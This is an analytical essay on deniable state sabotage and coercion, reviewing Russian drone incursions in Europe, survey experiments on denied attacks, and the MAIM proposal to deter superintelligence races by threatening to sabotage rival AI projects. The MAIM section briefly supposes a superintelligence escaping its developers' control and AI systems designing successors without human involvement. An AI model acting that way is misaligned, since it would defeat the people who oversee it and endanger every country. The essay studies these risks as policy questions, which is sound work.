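Belgium hosts about €193 billion in frozen Russian assets at Euroclear, a financial depository, and the European Union wanted to use them to back a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. Iven and colleagues argue that six weeks of drone incursions led the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, to veto the plan. But De Wever had publicly objected to the legal and financial risk for Belgium at the start of October, before most of the drones appeared. In December, EU leaders agreed to borrow the €90 billion on the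 markets instead. Russia gained something by keeping its assets out of the loan, but the EU still promised Ukraine the money.

The Polish case is weaker. In September 2025, more than 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Iven and colleagues say that the Coalition of the Willing, the countries considering sending troops to Ukraine, has since limited itself to planning for after the war. But on September 4, several days before the drones arrived, the coalition had already said its deployment would follow a ceasefire or peace.

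I think IISS is closer to the truth, but total aid only shows what Europe sent, and nobody can observe what it would have sent without the sabotage. Money spent on drone defenses at airports could have bought ammunition for Ukraine, and if a hesitant minister dropped an idea before proposing it, there would be no record.

### Publicizing attacks or playing them down

On August 4, 2026, German authorities found a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport and defused it. On September 1, the government publicly blamed Russia. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, cited police work, intelligence, and components familiar from other Russian operations. Germany said it would close a Russian consulate and a cultural center and seek more sanctions. Its foreign minister added that Germany could react more strongly at any time but did not need to yet. Moscow called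 the accusation contrived.

Diaz favors this kind of response when confidence is high. He argues that every timely public attribution makes the next attack harder to deny and more damaging to the attacker. He also recommends that governments decide in advance how sure they need to be for each response and sort intelligence by how safely they can release it, and that they prefer reversible measures. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a reversible measure does less harm to a wrongly accused state, so a government can justify it on weaker evidence.

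He admits that attribution can speed up escalation and expose intelligence sources. There is also little evidence that attribution deters Russia. The CIA and MI6 chiefs publicly blamed Russia for sabotage in September 2024, and two years later IISS reported more arson and more explosives. According to CNN's *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (2026), IISS also found that arrests, expulsions and closed consulates had not deterred Moscow.

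Greene wants governments to act on patterns of activity without waiting for courtroom proof in each case. He argues that they should make their thresholds clear to Moscow, keep the form of retaliation unpredictable, and accept some managed escalation now to avoid uncontrolled escalation later. He would have militaries and intelligence services coordinate the response, with a range of consequences prepared in advance.

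However, a pattern is weaker evidence if some of its incidents were accidents, and the Baltic record mixes probable accidents with possible attacks. Clear thresholds also let a state using salami tactics work out how far it can go without provoking a response. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Greene's own diagnosis. If Russian services treat exposure as proof of their relevance and pressure as confirmation, it is not obvious why more consistent punishment would restrain them. His best answer is that Europe should aim to constrain Russia by breaking up the networks and seizing the ships, which would help whatever the services thought about it.

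Governments that play incidents down avoid demands to retaliate, as Carson argued about Korea. Barbashin adds that each publicized incident gives parties opposed to aiding Ukraine a chance to blame their own government's policy instead of Moscow. Researchers have tested how voters react to denied attacks, in one case with a fictional explosion at a NATO base. Staying silent becomes harder as the attacks get more dangerous, and IISS warns that a mass-casualty attack could bring calls for retaliation and divide European governments.

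Publicity also makes it harder for a government to give in, an effect that neither Diaz nor Greene stresses. Once Germany has accused Russia of trying to blow up a plane, any later cut in German aid to Ukraine will look like surrender. The accusation closes Troitskiy's off-ramp, so Moscow has less to gain from threatening Germany.

Iven and colleagues want Europe to announce that it will answer every attack with enough additional aid to Ukraine to hurt Russia more than the attack hurt Europe, and to have the money and legal authority ready. This rule fits their reading of Russia's motive, since sabotage would then increase the aid it was meant to prevent. It would also make attribution matter much more than it does now, because a crew that carelessly dragged its anchor could trigger a shipment of missiles, and anyone who wanted Ukraine to receive more weapons would have a reason to stage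 an attack.

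## Survey experiments on denied attacks

Nobody can know how Germans would have reacted if Moscow had admitted responsibility for the explosive drone at Leipzig instead of denying it. Comparing denied attacks with admitted ones does not isolate the effect of denial, because governments choose which attacks to deny and probably deny the ones where they expect denial to help. An experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly assigned groups the same story with one detail changed.

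*The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, by Pischedda and Cheon, describes an experiment about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, by Bloch and McManus (2024), documents three experiments about attacks on American oil tankers. Pischedda and colleagues used a scenario in which an invented group carried out a terrorist attack. For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked US Army cadets at West Point about an attack on American soldiers in Somalia.

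| Scenario | Participants | What varied | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at a NATO base in Poland | 854 US residents | Russia claims or denies it | Support for complying, for an air strike and for war |
| Two US tankers sunk in the Persian Gulf | 954, 477 and 492 Americans | The attacker claims or denies it | Support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war |
| Terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties | 402 US adults | It hits the reader's country or another; the group claims it or does not | Confidence about who did it, and emotions |
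| Attack on US troops in Somalia | 735 West Point cadets | Cyber or armed attack; by Iran's army, Iranian-backed insurgents or insurgents with no known sponsor | Preferred response |

Only the experiment about Poland measured support for giving the attacker what it wanted, so it is the only direct test of coercion. The others measured blame or the desire to retaliate.

### Whether people would give in

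The Polish base in the story was supplying weapons to Ukraine. All the participants in the May 2022 survey read that President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if NATO kept sending arms. They also read that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but could not rule out an accident. Some then learned that Russia had claimed responsibility, and the rest learned that it had denied responsibility.

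People who read the denial were less willing to stop supplying the weapons, but they were not significantly less willing to bomb a Russian base in Ukraine or go to war with Russian forces there. The denial therefore reduced Russia's leverage somewhat without making Russia detectably safer. Pischedda and Cheon's summary gives no figures for either result, so it does not show how much leverage Russia lost.

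A denial may leave the demand unclear or, as O'Rourke objected, make the attacker look less committed. The target may also conclude that a government willing to lie about an attack would lie about stopping its attacks.

Confusion about the demand cannot explain much here, because both groups read Putin's warning. The experiment does not separate the other two explanations, doubts about Russia's resolve and doubts about its word. A simpler explanation is that Russia's denial left open the possibility of an accident, which its admission ruled out, and an accident would give people no reason to stop arming Ukraine. If a quarter of the people who read the denial thought the ammunition had exploded by accident, and only people who blamed Russia would consider complying, support for complying could fall by a quarter even if nobody doubted Russia's resolve or its word.

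The participants were also unusual targets. They were Americans, whose country was sending weapons, but the explosion had not hurt them. Poles might have been more frightened or more defiant.

### Whether a denial calms people down

Bloch and McManus found that denials can reduce the desire to retaliate. Their participants read a short, news-style report in which attackers sank two American tankers. In the first experiment, independent observers said the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. Iran's foreign minister then either claimed responsibility or denied involvement.

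The researchers combined support for the four possible responses into an index from 0 to 100. The denial lowered the index by 13.85 points. Support for air strikes fell by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent.

In the second experiment they replaced Iran with Qatar, which has much friendlier relations with the United States. The denial's effect was about half again as large, at roughly 21 points. In the third they returned to Iran but added a great deal of evidence. Sailors identified the ships, Washington released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and press investigations indicated that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The denial now had less than a quarter of its original effect, no more than about 3.5 points, which did not meet the threshold for statistical significance the researchers had set in advance.

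Bloch and McManus designed all three stories to make the attacker's responsibility obvious. But a reasonable reader could doubt it in the first two, where unnamed observers said only that some ships "looked like" Iranian ones. The results from those two stories are therefore better evidence about denials that leave some room for doubt than about denials that everyone can see through.

The target government often controls how much doubt remains. It can remove most of a denial's calming effect by publishing its evidence, so a president who wants to avoid a war has a reason to withhold it, as Truman did with the evidence of Soviet pilots over Korea. In an earlier experiment, Hedgecock and Sukin found that how certain the government sounded had a large effect on public support for retaliation when people had no other evidence.

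Russia's denial did not have a similar effect in the Polish experiment, which is harder to explain. That story explicitly left open the possibility of an accident, so a denial should have been easier to believe than Iran's. The choice of responses does not explain the difference either, because support for air strikes and war fell most, in percentage terms, after Iran's denial.

The most likely explanation is that the attacker was Russia. Bloch and McManus expect denials to matter less when the attacker is militarily strong, because fewer people want to escalate in the first place. If 20 percent of Americans favored an air strike after Russia admitted the attack, and a denial reduced that support by 22 percent, as it did for Iran, support would fall by 4.4 points to 15.6 percent. With 854 people divided evenly between two groups, the drop would have to be about 5 points to be statistically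 significant. If 60 percent had favored a strike to begin with, the same proportional effect would have been a drop of 13 points, which the researchers would almost certainly have detected.

Three months into the invasion of Ukraine, Americans may also have put little trust in Russian denials. Either way, the Polish experiment is weak evidence that denials never limit escalation, though it is better evidence that an attacker cannot count on them to do so.

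### Why a false denial might help

Bloch and McManus tested three explanations for why people react less strongly to a denied attack. The simplest is that some people believe the denial. They may distrust their own government and media, or they may dislike the idea of war and prefer to think the accused country is innocent.

A denial may also protect the target's reputation. Schelling observed that declining a public invitation to play chicken is itself a way of playing. An attacker that boasts of an attack makes such an invitation, whereas one that denies it lets the target pretend not to know. Bloch and McManus compare the target to a teacher, who can plausibly fail to notice a student reading a phone but not one holding up a newspaper.

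The last explanation is that a denied attack feels less insulting. People feel humiliated when they think someone has deliberately lowered their standing, and even an unconvincing denial suggests that the attacker did not want to lower it in public.

The researchers asked participants how sure they were of the attacker's guilt, how much they thought the country's reputation would suffer if it did nothing, and how insulted they felt. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs because of a particular belief or feeling. When Iran was the attacker and the evidence was limited, uncertainty accounted for 32 percent of the drop in support for escalation, concern about reputation for 22 percent, and insult for 10 percent. In the story about Qatar, uncertainty accounted for 60 percent. When the evidence against Iran was overwhelming, uncertainty and reputation still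 contributed, but insult did not.

These shares are rough estimates. The researchers could randomly assign the denial, but not what people believed or felt about it. Someone who hates war might be both slower to blame Iran and less willing to bomb it, whatever Iran said. The explanations can also overlap, since people who doubt that Iran attacked have less reason to feel insulted by Iran. The first experiment's three shares add up to 64 percent, but only 45 percent in an alternative analysis that lets the beliefs and feelings affect one another.

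For a coercer, why people are calmer matters as much as how much calmer they are. A person who doubts that Iran attacked has no reason to concede anything to Iran, but someone who is sure of it and feels less insulted or less worried about the country's reputation might still give way. In the first experiment, reputation and insult together accounted for only about 4 of the nearly 14 points. The rest came from uncertainty or from causes the researchers did not identify. Public uncertainty would harm the coercer less if leaders did not share it, but these experiments did not include leaders.

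Denials may also backfire. In the third experiment, once the analysis set aside the effect of uncertainty, the denial made people slightly more willing to escalate, perhaps because some of them resented such an obvious lie. This remaining effect was not statistically significant, so it does not disprove Bloch and McManus's expectation that people who saw through a denial would understand that it was not really meant to deceive them.

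### Anger and confident blame

Pischedda and colleagues tested their idea that anger makes victims of an attack more certain than outsiders about who did it, even when both have the same information. Psychological research suggests that angry people feel more certain, want someone to blame, examine evidence superficially and dismiss any that contradicts what they already believe.

In one survey experiment, participants read about a bombing in either "your country" or "a foreign country" and saw a photograph of a ruined building. In the story, intelligence agencies and the media suspected the Sons of Freedom, a fictional group that wanted foreign troops to leave its homeland. The group claimed the attack in only some versions. Participants chose the most likely culprit from a list and said how confident they were.

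When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 percent of respondents whose own country was hit were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom had done it, compared with 34 percent when the attack was abroad. The difference disappeared when the group claimed responsibility. This fits the theory, because anger has less effect on whom people blame when there is little doubt about who did it.

People in the attacked country were also more likely to say that anger best described how they felt (33 percent versus 20 percent). Anger explained about a quarter of the gap in confident blame (about 4 of the 17 points). As the researchers had predicted, fear did not help explain the gap, although it was also more common in the attacked country.

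Only about 100 people read each version, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 4 to 30 points. The researchers asked about feelings last because naming an emotion tends to weaken it, but this order means that some people may have become angry after deciding who was guilty rather than before.

Even if the theory is right, much of the audience missed the signal from an unclaimed attack. Nearly half of the respondents in the attacked country were not even somewhat confident about who was responsible, although the story named the likely culprit. An attacker hoping for public pressure on the government to withdraw its troops would have had to rely on the other half. Those people would also have been angrier on average, and anger may make people less willing to concede. The experiment did not ask about concessions or retaliation.

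After the American battleship Maine sank off Cuba in 1898, "Remember the Maine" became a slogan for war with Spain, although nobody had established that Spain was responsible. By contrast, when suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, Presidents Clinton and Bush suspected al Qaeda but did not retaliate because they lacked conclusive evidence. Leaders who have to order retaliation may want more proof than survey respondents do.

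### Cyberattacks and proxies

Sukin and Hedgecock's finding appears to be the opposite of Bloch and McManus's. Among their cadets, 40.7 percent chose an escalatory response to a cyberattack, compared with 5.0 percent for an armed attack. The cadets also escalated more often against insurgents (27.5 percent) than against the Iranian army (13.5 percent).

The two studies tested different things, however. Sukin and Hedgecock did not show the cadets a denial. They treat an attack as more deniable if it is a cyberattack rather than an armed attack, or if a proxy carries it out. Every version of their story had the same casualties, four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians, but cadets may see cyberattacks and armed attacks differently for reasons unrelated to deniability.

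Sukin and Hedgecock's definition of escalation also affects the result. Cadets could do nothing, denounce the attack, impose sanctions, or use cyber or armed force against either the insurgents or a state. A response counts as escalation if it moves from cyber to armed force or from the proxy to its sponsor. After an armed attack by the Iranian army, no response on the list can qualify, because the attack already involved armed force by a state. After a cyberattack by Iranian-backed insurgents, three can: an armed attack on the insurgents, a cyberattack on Iran, and an armed attack on Iran.

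The researchers acknowledge this and argue that real governments also have fewer ways to escalate after a more serious attack. They compare the cadets' choices with what random choices would have produced. The figures below are for attacks by Iranian-backed insurgents.

| | Escalate | Respond in kind | De-escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack, random choice** | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| **Cyberattack, cadets' choice** | 54% | 30% | 16% |
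| **Armed attack, random choice** | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| **Armed attack, cadets' choice** | 9% | 48% | 43% |

If respondents had chosen at random, escalation would have been 14 percentage points more common after the cyberattack, because they were given more ways to escalate. The actual difference was 45 points, so the longer list of options does not explain most of it.

A difference in escalation rates could also come from how Sukin and Hedgecock classify responses. Suppose every cadet always wanted an armed strike on the insurgents. Sukin and Hedgecock would record this as escalation after a cyberattack but as a response in kind after an armed attack. The escalation rate would then be 100 percent after a cyberattack and zero after an armed attack, even though the type of attack had no effect on what the cadets wanted to do.

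When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When insurgents with known ties to Iran attacked, only 7 percent did, although 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the ties were strong. Fewer cadets also called for an armed strike on a state after a cyberattack than after an armed attack. On this measure, the more deniable attacks drew milder responses, which is closer to what Bloch and McManus found than the escalation rates are.

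Sukin and Hedgecock explain both results by picturing escalation as a ladder. Deniable attacks are on the lower rungs, where going up a step has relatively mild consequences, so people are willing to escalate to deter another attack. They still end up lower than if they had started near the top. The cadets' written explanations broadly fit this account. Their most common word stem was the one in "proportional," and several cadets wanted to hit the insurgents hard enough to discourage them without starting a war with their sponsor.

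About a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to answer it with armed force. The results therefore do not support the idea that cyberattacks lead only to retaliation in cyberspace. A state that kills soldiers with a cyberattack may face armed retaliation.

The political scientist Scott Williamson used experiments in three surveys to test how people react to attacks by proxies. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, he found that people blamed a state less when it acted through a proxy, but wanted forceful retaliation against the proxy as much as they would have against the state. Together with the cadets' answers, this suggests that using a proxy mostly redirects retaliation from the sponsor to the proxy. That suits a sponsor that can easily replace its proxies, as Russia seems able to do with the people it pays to set fires in Europe.

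A proxy that hides its sponsor well does not necessarily suit a coercer, because the target also needs to know whose demand to consider. Of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no known sponsor, 104 thought no state supported the insurgents. Only 44 suspected Iran, while 29 suspected China and 20 suspected Russia. A real government would probably guess better, because it would have intelligence reports and know which disputes it was involved in. But a coercer relying on these cadets to work out its identity would mostly have failed.

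### From citizens and cadets to leaders

Citizens do not decide whether to retaliate or give in, but they can influence those who do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats that surveyed 800 people in Britain, cites experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo on members of the Israeli parliament. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favored it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. *Out of the Loop Again* also argues that leaders find it easier to back down when the public is willing to. By that logic, Russia's denial in the Polish experiment would have made it harder for Washington to concede.

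Pischedda and colleagues also argue that surveys of the public offer some insight into how leaders think, since several studies have found that foreign policy elites respond to experiments much as ordinary people do. The argument is more convincing for emotions than for uncertainty, because leaders may be just as angry as everyone else but have intelligence agencies to tell them who attacked.

Bloch and McManus therefore expect leaders to be less uncertain than the public, but at least as sensitive to reputation and insult. They expect the reverse in countries that were not attacked, where people have little reason to feel insulted and may welcome an excuse to stay out. If they are right, a denial would give a coercer roughly what it wants from each audience. But they did not test these predictions on leaders or on people in third countries.

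They are also hopeful that their results apply outside the United States, because they found no clear sign that the effect of a denial depended on traits such as hawkishness, nationalism or trust. But nine of their 60 tests for such differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The nine showed no consistent pattern, but they leave some reason for doubt.

Abramson and Baram studied how real governments responded to publicly known cyber intrusions in the Gulf. They found that states tried to save face and avoid escalation even when they were highly confident about who was responsible (cited in Sukin and Hedgecock).

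West Point cadets are closer to military decisions than the general public is. Most of those surveyed were in their last two years and would soon be junior officers, who may have some say in whether to respond to a small attack in the field. But they would have no authority over the decisions that matter most here, whether to impose sanctions on Iran or strike it. Earlier research found cadets more hawkish than civilians, and 61.5 percent of this group agreed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed. Their answers probably overstate how readily a president would use force.

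Surveys also have limits that a better sample would not remove. *Wargames as Data* (2023) notes that surveys are short, and that respondents may answer without weighing the consequences and tend to describe their ideals instead of what they would do. It is also hard to build an opponent who reacts into a survey. Sukin and Hedgecock mention a wargame at the US Naval War College in which officers were cautious about using cyber operations because they feared retaliation.

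Survey experiments have no opponent who reacts, which is a particular problem for studying coercion. A real target learns whether the attacks stop after it gives in or get worse after it refuses, but a survey respondent makes one choice and never learns what follows. The Polish experiment can show that people are less willing to comply after a denial, but not whether they would change their minds after a second explosion, or after a month of quiet that followed a small concession.

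None of these experiments included a private message. Participants in the Polish experiment could not learn that Russia had denied the attack in public but had privately explained what would end such attacks, as China may have done in Geneva over Volt Typhoon. Bloch and McManus compared flat denials only with open admissions. They left out silence and ambiguous statements, which they expect to calm people less than a flat denial. Participants who considered stopping the weapons were considering a policy that everyone would notice, whereas a minister might delay one shipment and blame the paperwork.

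The Polish result therefore applies most directly to an attacker that hopes to frighten voters into changing their government's policy. A more direct test of quiet coercion would present officials with a public denial, a private demand and a promise to stop, then ask what they would concede if they could keep the concession secret.

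## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

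The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

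### Who would threaten whom

The proposal mainly concerns the United States and China, which would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. A rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might develop weapons that let it dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control, the AI might endanger every country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act on these fears without waiting to see which comes true.

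Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a forecast. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects from the recommendation that they make this standoff more stable.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying on its rival's progress. It could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To make the standoff safer, states under the proposal would discuss their limits, agree on inspections and build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation, which means leaving those projects vulnerable to attack.

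### Where the line is

The proposal's clearest demand is that countries not begin an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. The first country to do this might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

The paper's appendix also lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology among the critical capabilities. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superintelligence in hacking or biology would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks said it would depend. He thought biological capabilities would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower.

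*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line that the deterring state can monitor and communicate. That state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened consequences must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must respond to what it stands to gain or lose.

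Abecassis thinks the most serious problem is the line that would trigger sabotage. A model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research, so a company can approach a recursion without intending to start one. AI can take over research gradually, as in Schelling's salami tactics, and no single step may seem to justify an attack. By the time everyone agrees that the research is fully automated, a rival may have little time to respond.

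Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This threat may have deterred a blackout, but it did not deter Volt Typhoon from entering energy companies' networks. A vague threshold may likewise deter a flagrant violation but not the gradual approach that critics expect in AI.

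The demand not to start a recursion is also harder to meet than it sounds. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for one, so their governments would have to make them abandon those plans. This brings the threat closer to compellence.

### Whether a rival could see it

Chips and large data centers are fairly easy to observe, but they only partly show how advanced a country's AI is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, points out that better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that research is spread across many sites, that progress may come in sudden spurts,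 and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology.

Suppose an intelligence service raises the alarm 80 percent of the time when a rival has begun a recursion and 20 percent of the time when it has not. If the chance that the rival had begun one was 10 percent before the alarm, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent, after it, so more than two thirds of the alarms would be false.

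A state that feared domination enough might attack on such evidence anyway. Its rival would then face an 80 percent chance of attack if it crossed the line and a 20 percent chance if it complied. As with Hanoi in 1964, the force of the threat depends on the difference between these two chances, here 60 percentage points. If a complying rival set off a false alarm half the time, the difference would fall to 30 points and the threat would be half as strong.

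RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," a phrase Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections and agreed limits. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice.

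MIRI's Abecassis considers the argument about inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power. Rivals could monitor that line more easily, but states would have to give up more, because complying would also delay other benefits of AI.

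### Whether the threat is believable

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A rival might also reach superintelligence before the attack came and use it to prevent the attack.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the target can deter the saboteur. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise doubts that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless.

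Leaders would have even less reason to attack if they thought superintelligence could not overcome nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the rival could hide and move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. In the same collection, Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

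Mueller also thinks China might not want to sabotage American projects at all, because sabotage would interrupt work it could copy. China could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then steal the results and try to apply them better.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that modern AI is easy to disrupt. It depends on fragile supply chains and on enormous data centers that are hard to put underground, and most AI companies have lax security. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare for such operations. Their reply addresses the doubts about capability better than the doubts about will, because an agency can prepare an attack even if no president would order it.

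They expect governments to find the will as the danger becomes clear to them, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also object that the RAND researchers call the threat "unilateral and coercive," arguing that the state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor. But a threat that works by changing a rival's decision is coercive even if it is made in self-defense.

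### Delaying a project or changing a decision

Sabotage can be useful without changing anyone's mind. If one country leads by eight months and sabotage delays it by six, its rival has only two months to make up. This is brute force in Schelling's sense, and it works even if the victim blames its own engineers for the delay.

According to MIRI's essay, sabotage is unlikely to do much more than delay an AI project. The essay cites Stuxnet, which probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

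Delaney's forecast shows why it helps to distinguish delay from deterrence. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then attack American AI and delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the first two estimates already give a chance of about 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6) for that delay, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

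The RAND researchers identified a reason why it might not. A government that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has destroyed, so it may as well try. Let *V* be the value of completing the project, *K* the cost of attempting it, and *s* the chance that sabotage ruins it. Continuing is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *K*.

If the prize is worth 100 and the attempt costs 5, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to make stopping the better choice. If it would succeed only 60 percent of the time, continuing would still be worth 35 (0.4 × 100 − 5), so the saboteur would also have to threaten certain punishment that outweighs that gain. Abecassis worries that MAIM's threat to make a project fail would therefore turn into a threat of much wider harm. He acknowledges that cautious leaders might stop sooner than the calculation suggests. However,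 leaders who fear that a rival will get there first might accept even worse odds.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if a state is determined to continue. The state would have to spend more on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. But in the example above, doubling the cost of the attempt to 10 would lower the required success rate only from 95 to 90 percent. The effect on research methods is more promising, since a company may be much more willing to give up one risky shortcut than the whole project.

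### Secret and announced sabotage

The target of a secret attack may not even realize that it was attacked. Fearon notes that when a complex system malfunctions, its operators may not know whether an adversary interfered or they made a mistake. Iran spent more than a year blaming Stuxnet's damage on other causes. An AI company that mistook sabotage for an engineering failure would try to fix the fault and continue, without learning that it had crossed anyone's red line.

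Even if its engineers recognized the attack, they would have to report it to the government and explain which part of their work might have provoked it. In the United States, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI, so a warning meant for the president might reach only a company's security team, much as Britain's message in Borneo seems to have reached only the Indonesian army.

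Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project no matter who might carry it out. This is plausible if the target already expects sabotage and knows what would provoke it. The attacker's identity would also matter less than in most of the earlier cases, since all the likely suspects would want the project to stop.

But they also write that if other communication fails, early attacks can serve as a message that a state has crossed a line. For that to work, the target has to recognize that it was attacked and connect the attack to the line. An anonymous saboteur might be enforcing a limit that it also obeys, or merely trying to catch up. In the second case, the target would have good reason to work faster.

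The table shows how this problem changes along the ladder.

| Response | Would the target recognize it? | Main danger for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Not if it goes well | Exposure, and suspicion of theft |
| Covert sabotage | Perhaps not | The target misses the warning |
| Open cyberattack | Yes | Retaliation |
| Physical attack on data centers | Yes | War |
| Attack on targets unrelated to AI | Yes, but perhaps not the connection to AI | A wider war |

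The early steps are supposed to give the target time to back down, but they are also the easiest to miss. A government could see an open attack as the first step, while the attacker believed the government had already ignored several warnings.

Announcing an attack would make the message clearer but invite retaliation that secrecy helps the saboteur avoid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

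A state could instead sabotage a project without publicly claiming responsibility, then privately tell the other government why it did so. Poznansky and Perkoski describe this kind of private claim. The state could deliver the message through the continuing talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. But the message would also give the target evidence of responsibility, which it could publish. Private exchanges can also leak, as the Geneva meeting about Volt Typhoon did within four months.

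### What a state would get by complying

Under MAIM, a state that restrains its AI projects can hope that its rivals will leave them alone and restrain their own. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own, which would make an American concession easier. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that data center inspections could eventually show each side that the other was complying.

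Inspections could reveal a forbidden project more easily than they could reveal a secret saboteur. If a compliant country's systems kept failing, it would have trouble telling whether its rival had broken the bargain by sabotaging them. The compliant country would also have left those systems exposed in order to comply.

Rivals might have less reason to attack if the leading country could reassure them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that fear of the United States using powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival could tempt them into preventive conflict. Delaney doubts that any promise could bind the United States once its lead was decisive. He mentions the option of building the promise into the AI itself, by requiring American systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. The promise would be even harder to believe if the leading country could use its advantage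 without anyone being able to show that it had broken its word.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which a rival has to strike or submit. Each country would continue its own research, watch the other closely, and make its AI infrastructure hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage attacks. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries.

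*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States deter theft and sabotage of its own AI by committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, which it says would fill a significant gap in American strategy. A detailed, largely classified policy would guide officials, while a shorter public statement would deliberately reveal less. As with other covert attacks, officials would have to determine that a failure was sabotage, and who was responsible, before they could respond.

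Resilience conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's work, because they fear that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic. Mazarr wants each side to be confident that its AI would survive an attack. A country that followed his advice would have less to fear from covert sabotage, but a rival that still wanted to stop it would have fewer options short of open force.

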